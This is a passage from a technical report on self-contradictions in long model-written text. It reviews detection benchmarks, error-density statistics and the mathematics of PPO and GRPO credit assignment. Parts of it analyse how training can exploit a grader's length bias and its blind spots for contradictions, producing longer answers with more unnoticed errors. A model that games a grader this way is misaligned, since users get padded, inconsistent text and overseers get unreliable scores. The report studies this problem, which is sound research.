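In a sample of 150 documents, half of them contradictory, human readers identified 26.7 percent of the contradictions with correct evidence, compared with 34.7 percent for GPT-4 and 10.7 percent for GPT-3.5. This matters for RLHF because raters can't mark an answer down for a contradiction they don't notice.

Recent work has tried to make the search more thorough. In *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a method could find every contradiction by flagging every sentence. They therefore measure both the share of inconsistent sentences that a method flags (recall) and the share of flagged sentences that are inconsistent (precision).

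Their own method asks a model to find inconsistent sentences, deletes them, and repeats the request on the shortened document until the model finds no more. In a final call, the model reviews everything it has flagged and drops the weaker cases. In tests with GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B, this was generally better than a single request at identifying the evidence of a contradiction, but not clearly better at deciding whether a document contained one. A single request therefore tends to miss some contradictions.

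All of these tests measure how well models find contradictions, not how often they write them. Planted contradictions may also be easier to find than natural ones. *CLASH* notes that no study of this kind had shown that a method can find real, previously unknown contradictions.

### Errors in 2,000 long stories

*Lost in Stories* describes ConStory-Bench, the test that has produced the largest count of contradictions in text that models wrote themselves. It consists of 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Some give only a minimal plot, and others give an opening to continue, an outline to expand, or a beginning and an end to connect. Fiction suits the purpose because a story sets its own facts, so a checker can spot a contradiction, such as a change in a character's eye colour, without consulting outside sources.

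A language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, does the checking in four stages:

1. It goes through the story with a separate prompt for each of five categories (timeline and plot, characters, the rules of the story's world, factual details, and narrative style) and extracts passages likely to be involved in an error.
2. It compares the passages in pairs and labels each pair consistent or contradictory.
3. For each contradiction it records the two quotations, the reason they clash and the type of error.
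4. It produces a structured report that includes the position of each quotation.

The five categories contain 19 types of error. Some are self-contradictions, such as a change in eye colour, but a dropped plot thread, a sudden shift in tone or an iPhone in Victorian London is not, at least under the stricter definition of Wang and colleagues. Most models rarely make purely stylistic errors, so these add little to the totals.

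The main measure is error density, the number of errors per 10,000 words:

density = errors / (words / 10,000)

The researchers calculate it for each story and then average over all of a model's stories. These are some of the results:

| Model | Errors per 10,000 words | Average words per story | Errors per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 0.113 | 9,050 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 8,929 | 0.37 |
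| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.541 | 3,724 | 0.15 |
| LongWriter-Zero | 0.669 | 13,393 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 1,241 | 0.09 |
| MiniMax-M1-80k | 3.447 | 1,442 | 0.38 |
| LongAlign-13B | 3.664 | 1,624 | 0.20 |

The highest density of reported errors is 32 times the lowest. GPT-5's rate is about one reported error per 88,000 words, roughly the length of a novel. GPT-5 and GPT-4o had the same number of errors per story, but GPT-5's stories were seven times as long. Long texts can be consistent. These models date from 2025 or earlier.

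The averages exaggerate the problems of models that write very short stories, because one error in a 500-word story gives a density of 20 per 10,000 words. LongAlign-13B averaged 0.20 errors and 1,624 words per story. Pooling all its stories gives about 1.2 errors per 10,000 words, a third of its official score. Over 90 percent of its stories had fewer than 1,000 words, far short of the length requested in the prompts.

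*Lost in Stories* also examined how uncertain two Qwen3 models were when they wrote the erroneous passages. The measure is entropy, calculated from the probabilities p of the most likely next tokens:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Entropy is zero when one token is certain and rises as the probability spreads over more candidates. In the smaller model, average entropy was 1.07 bits over whole stories and 1.28 bits in the erroneous passages, which is 19 percent higher. In the larger model, entropy was 12 percent higher in the erroneous passages. The researchers conclude that models tend to make these errors when they are uncertain.

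That is plausible, but contradictions often involve names, ages, dates and places, and a model has many options whenever it writes one, whether or not the detail contradicts anything. Comparing erroneous details with correct details of the same kind would show whether higher entropy is specific to errors.

### A test with 1,000 planted errors

To validate the checker, the researchers had a Qwen3 model write 200 stories with 1,000 deliberate errors, 200 in each category. The checker reported 622 errors, of which 550 were planted ones. Its precision was therefore 0.884 and its recall 0.550. These combine into an F1 score:

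F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.678

Two professional web novelists searched the same stories for the planted errors. In the main discussion of the test, their F1 is 0.281, with 171 errors found. In the accompanying table, it is 0.229, with an average of 138.5 errors found. By either set of figures, they missed more than four-fifths of the errors.

This result doesn't show how well a careful human editor would do. The writers finished all 200 stories within two days, for a dollar a story. The paper doesn't give the length of the stories, but the model that wrote them averaged about 5,400 words per story in the main benchmark. At that length, each writer would have needed 72 hours to read all 1.1 million words at an ordinary pace of 250 words a minute. The result is better evidence about people who read quickly, as paid raters may also do.

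The checker's false reports can also make up much of a model's score when real errors are this rare. It made 72 reports that matched no planted error, or 0.36 per story, which is about as many as all the errors it reported per story for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the 72 may have been real errors that the Qwen3 model made by accident. The rate of false reports must also be lower in some stories, since the checker reported only 0.09 errors per story for GPT-5.

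Two of the five sample detections in *Lost in Stories* look doubtful. In one, a narrator lives under the ruins of a forgotten opera house and later recounts a night when the house was full of anticipation. The passages don't conflict if that night came before the house fell into ruin. In the other, a narrator began hitchhiking ten years before the millennium and later mentions having spent about six years on the road. The checker took the first passage to mean ten years of hitchhiking, but the passages agree if the conversation takes place around 1996. A third sample is a clear contradiction, in which one twin has blue eyes and eleven paragraphs later the twins have matching emerald ones.

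### More text, more pairs

The number of pairs of claims in a text grows faster than the number of claims, as the earlier example of six and twelve statements showed. A text with n claims has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten claims make 45 pairs and forty make 780. If one pair in 1,000 were contradictory, a text with ten claims would contain 0.045 contradictions on average. A text four times as long, with forty claims, would contain 0.78, about 17 times as many. This calculation doesn't appear in any of the studies, but it helps in interpreting their results.

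Dividing by length would not remove the effect, because the number of contradictions per claim would still rise more than fourfold, from 0.0045 to 0.0195. More of the contradictions would also appear late in the text, since the fortieth claim has 39 earlier claims it could contradict and the tenth has only nine. The totals could therefore rise steeply, and the later parts could look worse, even if the model wrote as carefully at the end as at the start.

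Errors grow more slowly than this in the ConStory-Bench stories. *Lost in Stories* plots the number of errors against length for two models and describes the increase as approximately linear, so the density of errors stays about the same. The correlation between length and errors was 0.973 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and 0.478 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The lower correlation means that Claude's errors followed a straight line less closely, but they may have grown just as fast.

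One likely reason for the slower growth is that most pairs of claims are unrelated. A sentence about the weather can't contradict one about a character's age. If each new claim shares its subject with roughly the same number of earlier claims, contradictions will grow in proportion to length. The checker could also be missing more contradictions in longer stories, which would make a steeper rise look linear.

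*Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) reports that a judge reading a whole story of 50,000 or 100,000 words lists far fewer contradictions than one would expect at that length, because it can't list them all. The paper therefore applies the ConStory-Bench method only to stretches of text close to the length the method was designed for.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConWriter*, tested length more directly. In ConStory-Bench each model largely chose its own length, so the longer stories may have differed from the shorter ones in other ways. Here the models had to write at least 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000 words from the same 20 prompts. The error densities for three newer models were as follows:

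| Model | 3,000 words | 6,000 words | 12,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.07 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Average | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.36 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the six other models given the same test all had a lower density of contradictions at 12,000 words than at 3,000. Li, Yang and colleagues still regard length as a risk. They attribute the drops to the habits of particular models, the small set of prompts, and dividing the count by length, which can dilute a few errors in a long story.

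The small set of prompts is a serious limitation. One error in a single 3,000-word story adds about 0.16 to the average over 20 stories, so Qwen3.5-Plus's score of 0.17 comes from one error. The same model made about eight errors at 12,000 words. GPT-5 made about two errors at 3,000 words and five at 12,000. With counts this low, a few errors more or fewer could reverse a model's trend. The test is good evidence against a steep increase in error density across all models, but it can't rule out a modest one.

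The study mainly aimed to reduce contradictions. Its ConWriter system has a model write one scene at a time, keeps a record of the characters, events and dates, checks each new scene against the record, and rewrites sentences that conflict with it. This lowered the average density of contradictions for the three models from 0.41 to 0.06 at 3,000 words and from 0.36 to 0.17 at 12,000. Without the record of changing facts, the density for DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 3,000 words was 0.75 instead of 0.13. Many contradictions seem to come from losing track of earlier details, which a model can partly avoid without further training.

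### Where the second passage falls

If consistency declined late in a story, contradictions should be concentrated near the end. *Lost in Stories* gives average positions for seven types of error, as percentages of the story's length. For each error, the checker records the positions of the original fact and the passage that contradicts it, and the distance between them.

| Type of error | Fact | Contradiction | Distance | Later passage |
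|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates and seasons | 22.6 | 48.9 | 29.7 | 50.6 |
| Rules of the story's world | 23.7 | 39.4 | 23.4 | 43.3 |
| Numbers and quantities | 23.4 | 40.6 | 23.8 | 43.9 |
| Geography | 20.4 | 39.2 | 31.0 | 45.3 |
| Names | 21.6 | 34.4 | 23.3 | 39.7 |
| Characters' memories | 21.8 | 38.2 | 25.4 | 42.7 |
| Narrative perspective | 13.7 | 12.2 | 4.7 | 15.3 |

The last column is this report's correction to the study's figures. It is needed because the passage that the checker labels the contradiction sometimes comes before the fact, as the averages for narrative perspective show. For any pair of passages, the later position is half the total of the two positions and the distance between them, so the average later position can be calculated from the study's averages.

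The contradictions occur on average between 34 and 49 percent of the way through the text, except for shifts of perspective, which usually occur within a few paragraphs. The researchers say the contradictions cluster between 40 and 60 percent, but their averages put only two of the seven types in that range. With the correction, the later passage is between 40 and 51 percent of the way through.

These positions mean little without an idea of what chance would produce. Suppose two clashing claims fall at random places in a story, with 0 as the start and 1 as the end. The later one stands before point x only if both do, which has a probability of x². Its average position is then

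∫₀¹ x · 2x dx = 2/3

If the two contradictory claims were placed by chance, the later one would be 67 percent of the way through the text on average and the earlier one 33 percent. In the stories, the later passages come well before the 67 percent point. Taken at face value, this is the opposite of what a late decline in consistency would produce.

The checker may, however, miss more errors towards the end. To estimate how much this could matter, suppose that clashes fall at random and that the checker catches every clash whose later passage is in the first 74 percent of the story, and none after that. It would catch 55 percent of all clashes (0.74² = 0.55), the same share as in the test with planted errors. The later passages of the clashes it caught would be, on average, 49 percent of the way through the story (two-thirds of 74 percent). No other pattern of misses with the same overall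 success rate could give a lower average.

Five of the corrected averages are even lower, between 40 and 45 percent. So missed late errors can't explain the whole gap if the checker catches errors in ordinary stories as well as it caught the planted ones. It may well catch fewer, since planted errors are probably more obvious. If it caught only 40 percent of ordinary contradictions, the same extreme pattern would give an average of 42 percent, close to what the study reports. The planted-error results aren't broken down by position, so they don't show whether the checker misses more errors near the end.

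Story structure could also explain part of the gap. An opening introduces characters, places, ages and dates, while later chapters often consist of action and dialogue with fewer new details. If checkable claims are concentrated in the first half, contradictions will be too. And if a character's eyes are blue in the first chapter and green in the fourth, seventh and tenth, a checker that quotes only the first contradiction will place the error in the fourth.

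GPT-5 is an exception for dates and seasons, where its contradictions appeared on average 91 percent of the way through the story. But it made only about 180 errors of all kinds in 1,990 stories, so this average probably comes from few cases. For the other models, the positions of the contradictions don't suggest that stories become less consistent towards the end, but the number of missed errors is too uncertain to rule this out. These positions also aren't evidence against the separate finding that accuracy falls in biographies and summaries.

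### Models with different training

None of these counts isolates the effect of reward training. ConStory-Bench includes no base models and doesn't test any model immediately before and after reinforcement learning. Comparing some of its closely related models gives mixed results. The "Thinking" version of Qwen3-235B, which reasons before it writes, had 0.559 errors per 10,000 words, compared with 1.447 for the ordinary version. But DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, had a higher error rate than its chat model, V3 (3.419 versus 2.422).

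Even if the two pairs gave the same result, they would not isolate the effect of reward training. The chat models have normally had some reward training too, and the reasoning models could plan their stories before writing them. The Thinking version of Qwen3-235B also wrote much longer stories than the ordinary version (an average of 5,424 words versus 3,246), which affects both the number of chances for a contradiction and the averaging of densities.

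LongWriter-Zero is the most relevant model in the benchmark because its developers used reinforcement learning specifically to make it write very long texts. It wrote more than any other model tested and still had a lower error density than most, which shows that a model trained on rewards to write at length can remain fairly consistent. But the benchmark has no score for the model its developers started from, so the training could have either lowered or raised the error density.

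## What the mathematics of training predicts about length and stopping

Where measurements from before and after reward training are missing, the training equations can still show whether a score makes each token of an answer more or less likely, including the end-of-sequence token. Such a derivation can show that training pushes towards longer answers, but only under its own assumptions, and it doesn't show how much this push matters in an actual training run.

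### From one score to every token

Without the KL penalty, the quantity that reward training maximises for a prompt x is

J = Σ π(y | x) R(y)

where the sum runs over every possible answer y and R(y) is the score of that answer. No computer can go through every possible answer. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, set out the standard way around this. Let ∇ stand for the gradient, the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises a quantity fastest. Because ∇ log π equals ∇π / π,

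∇J = Σ π(y | x) R(y) ∇ log π(y | x)

This is an average over answers that the policy itself writes, so a sample of its answers gives an estimate. The logarithm turns the product of the token probabilities into a sum:

∇J = average of R(y) × [∇ log π(y₁ | x) + ∇ log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + …]

The single score multiplies the term for every token. If an answer scores 1.4, that number multiplies the terms for its first word, its last word and its end-of-sequence token alike. Reinforcement learning normally credits an action only with rewards that come after it, but this makes no difference here because the score comes after every token.

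Subtracting a number from the score doesn't change the average gradient, as long as the number doesn't depend on which token the policy chose. This is because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so an equal push on all of them cancels out. A good choice is the expected score at that point in the answer. The difference is called the advantage, and it is positive if the token led to a better result than expected and negative if the result was worse.

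Over many samples, the average push on a token's probability is proportional to the difference the token makes to the expected score. This is why a single late score can discourage a contradiction, if the grader detects the contradiction. The basic equation does not itself favour contradictions or long answers, so any such preference must come from the scores or from how a particular algorithm estimates the advantage and adds up the terms.

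### A signal that fades towards the start

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm of early RLHF, estimates the advantage with a critic. This is a second model that predicts the final score from the text so far. If V_t is its prediction just before token t, and T is the last token, each token brings the following change:

- every token before the last: δ_t = V_{t+1} − V_t
- the last token: δ_T = R − V_T

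Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) adds up these changes from token t onwards, with weights that shrink by a factor λ at each step:

A_t = δ_t + λ δ_{t+1} + λ² δ_{t+2} + …

At λ = 0, the estimate uses only the change at the token itself, so it varies little but includes the critic's errors. At λ = 1, the predictions in between cancel out and leave R − V_t, which is right on average but noisy. Developers set λ to 1 or to a value between 0 and 1.

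The score itself enters only through the last change, so a token k steps before the end receives it with a weight of λᵏ. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, give 0.95 as a common value of λ. The weights fall off quickly at that value:

| Steps before the end | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1 |
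| 50 | 0.08 | 0.61 | 1 |
| 200 | 0.00004 | 0.13 | 1 |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.00004 | 1 |

With λ = 0.95, a token 200 steps before the end receives about 0.00004 of the direct final signal, while each of the last few tokens receives most of it. Late tokens get more of the direct signal than early ones, or the same amount if λ is 1. This counts against the simple view that late decline occurs because training neglects the end of long answers.

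The critic still gives early tokens a training signal. Suppose the answer about the Orley Valley line, which gives the line nine stations near the start and eleven in the last sentence, has an expected score of 0.8 until the contradiction lowers it to 0.5. A critic that detects the contradiction immediately lowers its prediction by 0.3 at the word "eleven". With λ = 0.95, that word gets an advantage of −0.3, and the word "nine", about 40 tokens earlier, gets −0.04. The words after "eleven" get no penalty. If the critic does not detect the contradiction and the drop appears only in the final score, the end-of-sequence token gets −0.3 and "eleven", about ten tokens earlier, gets −0.18, so some of the penalty falls on harmless closing words.

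In both cases, most of the penalty falls on the later statement, even if the earlier one was false. This kind of training would teach the policy to agree with what it has already written. That reduces contradictions, but it could also encourage the snowballed explanations that Zhang, Press and colleagues found.

A fixed λ treats short and long answers differently, since the first token of a 50-token answer gets some of the final signal and the first token of a 1,000-token answer gets almost none. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, warn that errors in the critic can then dominate what early tokens learn. Following two earlier methods, they make λ depend on the length L of the answer:

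λ = 1 − 1 / (αL)

The first token then receives about exp(−1/α) of the final signal, whatever the answer's length. With α = 0.4, the value they chose, this is 8 percent. λ is 0.9875 for a 200-token answer and 0.9975 for a 1,000-token answer. The last tokens still get the strongest direct signal, but the signal no longer vanishes at the start of a long answer.

Qi and colleagues tested this on a small reasoning model trained on 1,460 mathematics problems it could already solve. A fixed λ of 0.99 raised the training reward fastest, but accuracy on a separate mathematics competition fell after an early peak. With λ = 1, the model learned more slowly, but its accuracy didn't fall in this way. The length-adaptive version gave the best compromise. The test measured correct final answers, so it provides no direct evidence on whether the text before them became more consistent.

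### One advantage for the whole answer

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that DeepSeek used for R1, does without a critic. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares their scores:

A_i = (R_i − average score of the group) / (standard deviation of the scores)

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If two of eight answers to a mathematics problem are right, each token in a right answer gets +1.73 and each token in a wrong one gets −0.58. The training signal is therefore as strong at the last token of an answer as at the first.

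The shared advantage does make credit assignment very coarse. If the Orley Valley answer scored well compared with the rest of its group, training would reinforce every word in it, including "eleven" in the sentence about the number of stations, even though that word made the answer worse.

Self-contradiction is hard to train away mostly because scores are noisy, and more samples can average out the noise. The number needed depends on how much a contradiction lowers the score compared with everything else that varies between answers. A contradiction that lowers the score by 0.02 points is hard to learn from when scores in a group of sampled answers differ by a whole point for other reasons. Several methods reduce the noise by scoring parts of an answer separately.

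In RLHF, dividing by the standard deviation can magnify a reward model's length bias when the answers in a group are about equally good. A bias too small to change the ranking of a good answer and a bad one can then have as much effect as a much larger one. Suppose a reward model gives four answers of 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens the scores 1.40, 1.41, 1.42 and 1.43. The advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, the same as if the scores were 1, 2, 3 and 4.

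When rewards come from checking whether answers are right, a group whose answers are all right or all wrong gives every answer an advantage of zero. *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) sampled eight answers to each problem in two common training sets. Only 46.9 percent of the problems in one set and 27.1 percent in the other produced both right and wrong answers. In RLHF, by contrast, reward models rarely give two answers exactly the same score, so almost every group pushes the policy in some direction, even when the differences between its answers are trivial.

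### Dividing by the length of the answer

The original GRPO formula first averages over the tokens within each answer and then over the answers in the group. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, showed that this seemingly harmless step creates a bias. Take two wrong answers, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, each with an advantage of −1:

- in the short answer, each token gets −1/100 = −0.01
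- in the long answer, each token gets −1/1,000 = −0.001

When both answers are wrong, training penalizes the end-of-sequence token of the short answer ten times as much as each token the long answer generated past that point. This shifts probability from stopping to continuing. The effect is reversed when both answers are right. With an advantage of +1, each token of the short answer gets +0.01 and each token of the long one gets +0.001, so training reinforces stopping early more strongly than continuing.

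Liu and colleagues correct this by dividing by a constant, such as the maximum permitted length, instead of by the length of each answer. With a constant of 1,000, every token in both wrong answers gets −0.001. They also stop dividing by the standard deviation, because that division gives extra weight to problems the model almost always or almost never solves. They call the result Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right".

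Liu and colleagues found the same flaw in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, some of them older than GRPO. The code divides by the length of the answer, although the PPO formula does not. They suspect that programmers carried this step over from pretraining, where every text fills a window of the same length and the division makes no difference. Developers also use some of these libraries for RLHF, so the finding matters beyond mathematics. With a reward model, the bias would apply to answers that score below or above expectation, rather than to wrong or right answers.

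To test the correction, Liu and colleagues trained a small base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on mathematics problems with both algorithms. In both runs, the answers grew longer as the reward rose. With GRPO they kept growing after the improvement slowed, whereas with Dr. GRPO they levelled off. Wrong answers on five mathematics tests were also much shorter with Dr. GRPO. This supports the idea that some of the growth was a side effect of the formula. But Dr. GRPO removes two divisions at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length.

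In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) varied which answers a model learned from. The model's task, Countdown, was to combine a few numbers to reach a target number. When training included wrong answers, the average length of wrong answers on the test problems fell at first and then rose substantially. When training used only right answers, wrong and right answers stayed about equally long.

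This fits the prediction that a weak penalty on long wrong answers makes them longer, but there is another possible explanation. The model that learned only from right answers solved fewer of the test problems (53.6 percent, compared with 71.4 percent for GRPO), so its wrong answers came from a different and probably easier set of problems. Samineni and colleagues attribute the lengthening to the combination of dividing credit equally among tokens and scaling by length, but their runs did not vary the two separately.

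### A theorem about PPO

Fatemi and colleagues object to this account of GRPO. They argue that as an answer gets longer, the sum over its tokens grows along with the number that divides it. They are right that the two wrong answers have the same total penalty of −1. But the policy either stops or continues at each token, and the per-token weights differ by a factor of ten.

Their own main result concerns PPO. In GAE, the final change R − V_T reaches the last token with weight 1, the one before it with weight λ, the one before that with λ², and so on. For a long answer these weights add up to 1 / (1 − λ), which is 20 when λ is 0.95. The final signal therefore has the same total effect in a long answer as in a short one. If the software then averages over T tokens, the loss, which is the quantity that training minimises, is proportional to

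−D / [T (1 − λ)] + an error of at most about ε / (1 − λ)

where D = R − V_T is the last change and ε is the largest step-to-step change in the critic's predictions before that. With D = −1 and λ = 0.95, a 100-token answer has a loss of about 0.2 and a 1,000-token answer a loss of about 0.02. With D = +1, the losses are −0.2 and −0.02. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that for any λ below 1, negative rewards favour longer answers and positive rewards favour shorter ones.

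The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- the only reward comes at the end, and it isn't discounted for arriving late
- the loss is an average over the tokens of each answer
- the critic's predictions change very little from one token to the next
- D has the same sign as the reward

Liu and colleagues call this averaging a flaw in the code. If the software divided by a constant instead, the main term would be the same for every long answer, and the preference for length would disappear from the theorem. The result therefore describes PPO with this way of averaging more than PPO itself.

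The theorem also makes the demanding assumption that the critic's prediction stays nearly flat. The main term shrinks as the answer gets longer, but the limit on the error does not, so the main term is certain to be larger only if ε is less than |D| / T. For an answer of 1,000 tokens and a D of size 1, that guarantee requires each prediction to differ from the one before it by less than 0.001. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel, so the result could hold under looser conditions. But a useful critic should change its prediction noticeably when an answer takes a wrong turn, and most of the information then arrives before the last token.

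The last assumption makes the theorem hard to apply to RLHF. Adding 5 to all of a reward model's scores would turn negative rewards into positive ones without changing any preference. Training depends instead on whether the answer did better or worse than the critic predicted, and a well-trained critic's predictions will be too low about as often as they are too high.

The theorem compares only the losses of whole answers, so it does not establish that training makes the policy less likely to stop. A smaller loss for a long wrong answer means that training discourages that answer less. How likely the policy is to stop after training depends on the combined effect of the updates from all the tokens in the sample.

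Fatemi and colleagues trained a small reasoning model with PPO on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every answer got a reward of −0.5. As the answers grew longer, the loss fell. The theorem predicts this pattern, but a correlation in such an extreme case is weak evidence about ordinary training. On problems that the model solved some of the time, its answers became shorter as its accuracy improved, under both PPO and GRPO.

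When GRPO was used on the four unsolvable problems, all the advantages were zero. This left only the KL penalty, and the answers shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. Whether constant failure lengthens or shortens answers can therefore depend on the training algorithm.

### What happens to the end-of-sequence token

Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff*, a paper that mainly proposes a way to score parts of an answer separately, examine the pushes on stopping directly. An answer of L tokens contains L − 1 tokens that continue the text and one that ends it. A positive advantage raises the probability of all of them. They count each push on a continuing token as pressure to lengthen and the push on the end-of-sequence token as pressure to shorten. For a group of N answers, the net pressure is

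Φ = Σ A_i (L_i − 2) = Σ A_i L_i

The 2 drops out because the advantages in a GRPO group add up to zero. When each reward is either 1 or 0, this becomes

Φ = N σ (average length of right answers − average length of wrong answers)

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose four of eight answers are right and σ is 0.5. If the right answers average 500 tokens and the wrong ones 300, the pressure is 8 × 0.5 × 200 = 800 in favour of longer answers. If the averages are the other way round, it is 800 in favour of shorter ones. If they are equal, it is zero. On this analysis, GRPO has no preference for length of its own and only amplifies an existing link between length and correctness.

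The count is rough. In the middle of a sentence, the end-of-sequence token already has almost no probability, so changing the next word's probability barely affects stopping. If the chance of stopping were the same at every step, correcting for this would change the size of Φ but not its sign. Real stopping probabilities vary, so even the sign is less certain than the formula implies. Han and colleagues also assume that every answer ends on its own. Answers that hit the length limit usually get no reward, which adds pressure against very long answers.

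These results conflict less with those of Liu and colleagues than they seem to, because the two papers analyse different losses. Han and colleagues give every token in the group the same weight, a variant known as token-level loss. Liu and colleagues criticise the version that averages the loss within each answer first, which gives tokens in short answers more weight.

Applying the same count to the averaged version, a calculation that appears in none of the papers, gives

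Σ A_i (L_i − 2) / L_i = 2 N σ (average of 1/L for wrong answers − average of 1/L for right answers)

This is also zero if right and wrong answers have the same mixture of lengths. But the averages of 1/L depend mostly on the shortest answers. Suppose a group contains two right answers of 550 tokens each and two wrong ones of 100 and 1,000 tokens. Both pairs average 550 tokens, so the token-level loss exerts no pressure on length. The averaged loss favours longer answers, because it heavily penalises stopping after 100 tokens. If the 100-token and 1,000-token answers were the right ones, it would favour shorter answers by the same amount. Dividing by length does introduce a bias, but its direction depends on whether the short answers tend to be wrong or right.

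Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about the averaged version in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*. They accept that dividing by length favours long wrong answers and short right ones, but consider the effect on GRPO minor because positive and negative samples generally balance. They don't test this separately, and the calculation above supports it only for groups in which right and wrong answers have similar lengths.

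The balance can break down in a related algorithm, group sequence policy optimization (GSPO). To keep training stable, both GRPO and GSPO clip updates, so they ignore further changes to a probability once it has moved far enough. GRPO clips individual tokens, whereas GSPO clips whole answers. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, clipping whole answers at the usual limits discards more wrong answers than right ones. The right answers then dominate training, and the division by length makes them push the model towards shorter answers. In a comparison that changed only the loss, the answers of a model trained to answer questions about images grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO.

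Answer length also depended on the training problems. Under GSPO, the same model's answers got shorter when it trained on questions about charts, tables and science, but longer when the training set also included competition mathematics, which requires longer reasoning. This fits the view that training amplifies any existing link between answer length and success on the training problems.

Checking that link requires comparing right and wrong answers to the same problem. Fatemi and colleagues report that one small reasoning model averaged 3,518 tokens in its right answers to a set of mathematics problems and 11,519 in its wrong ones. By Han's formula, a gap like this would push the model strongly towards shorter answers. But the averages cover the whole set, and hard problems tend to produce both longer answers and more errors. On any one problem, the longer attempts could still be correct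 more often.

Han's sum applies to preference scores as well. For scores of any kind it can be rewritten as

Φ = N × (correlation between score and length) × (standard deviation of length)

If a reward model has a length bias, the correlation between length and score tends to be positive even when the longer answers are no better, and GRPO then pushes towards longer answers. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so the size of the bias in points doesn't appear in the formula. In the earlier example with scores from 1.40 to 1.43, the correlation is perfect and the pressure is as strong as it would be with scores from 1 to 4. For RLHF, the reward model's scoring is therefore a more likely source of excess length than the algorithm's treatment of the end-of-sequence token.

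### When another sentence raises the score

A simple rule shows how a grader's length bias could interact with contradictions. It is an illustration and comes from none of the papers. Suppose that one more sentence raises the score by a small amount because the grader favours length, but that the sentence may also contradict something earlier. Adding it raises the expected score as long as

gain from length > (chance of a contradiction) × (chance that the grader notices) × (penalty)

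Suppose an extra sentence adds 0.02 to the reward and has a 0.05 chance of introducing a contradiction, with a penalty of 1 if the grader notices it. If the grader notices 80 percent of contradictions, the expected penalty is 0.05 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.04. This is more than the gain, so training favours stopping. If the grader notices only 20 percent, the expected penalty is 0.01 and training favours the extra sentence. The expected penalty equals the gain at a notice rate of 40 percent, so the prediction depends heavily on what share of contradictions real graders catch, which controlled tests can measure.

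Over many samples, training makes the policy more likely to stop or to add a sentence, depending on which choice has the higher average score. The policy doesn't have to calculate these averages.

With fixed numbers, the rule favours either stopping at once or continuing up to the length limit. In a more realistic version, the chance of a contradiction grows with the number of earlier claims. Suppose each sentence makes one claim, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contradicting each earlier one. Adding sentences then stops raising the score at about 25 claims if the grader detects 80 percent of contradictions, and at about 100 if it detects 20 percent. On average, an answer with 25 claims would contain 0.3 contradictions, and one with 100 claims would contain about 5.

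In this example, a less attentive grader makes answers four times as long and contradictions about 16 times as frequent, although the policy is no more likely to make any particular pair of claims contradict each other. The example probably overstates the increase in contradictions, because errors in the ConStory-Bench stories grew roughly in proportion to length. The rule also leaves out everything else that affects a score, such as usefulness and factual errors, and the KL penalty.

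In RL with checkable answers, a contradiction goes unpenalised if it doesn't change the final answer, and another sentence raises the expected reward only if it makes a correct answer more likely. Training can therefore favour a long text with contradictions in it if the extra attempts lead to the right answer more often. Once further text stops improving the chance of a correct answer, the model gains no reward by continuing.

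## Tests of what graders reward and what they miss

In the simple rule above, training favours one more sentence if the grader's bonus for length outweighs the penalties for the contradictions it detects. The grader may be a reward model, a general language model acting as a judge, or a person. Researchers can measure the bonus and the penalties by changing only one feature of an answer and comparing the scores. Such a test gives better evidence of what affects the score than a correlation in ordinary data, where longer answers usually also contain more information. It tests only the grader, since no policy learns from the scores.

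### The same content at two lengths

Length bias is a grader's tendency to score longer answers higher when their content is no better. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, tested for it by having GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers from a large collection of preference pairs. Some rewrites were meant to change only the length, by adding or deleting filler, repeated sentences and redundant phrases. A classifier filtered out any of these that changed the meaning. Other rewrites kept the length and changed the content, for example by removing details or substituting different information.

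A small reward model chose between the two original answers, then chose again several times with one answer rewritten to different lengths. The researchers classed a pair as length-biased if more than half of these rewrites reversed the original choice, which happened in 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47.4 percent).

That figure covers only pairs in which the preferred answer was the longer one, about a third of the collection, so it does not show that length decides nearly half of all preferences. The grader was also weak. A closely related reward model scored 48.6 percent on RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs on which guessing gives 50. A model this weak might change its choice because of the new wording rather than the new length.

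Kim and colleagues got a clearer result using pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. They kept only pairs in which the user had preferred a much shorter answer. The related reward model matched the user's choice only 24.9 percent of the time, about half the rate expected by chance. After further training on the rewritten pairs, the rate rose to 49.3 percent. The training removed most of the bias towards longer answers, but on these pairs the model was still no better than chance at identifying the answer people preferred.

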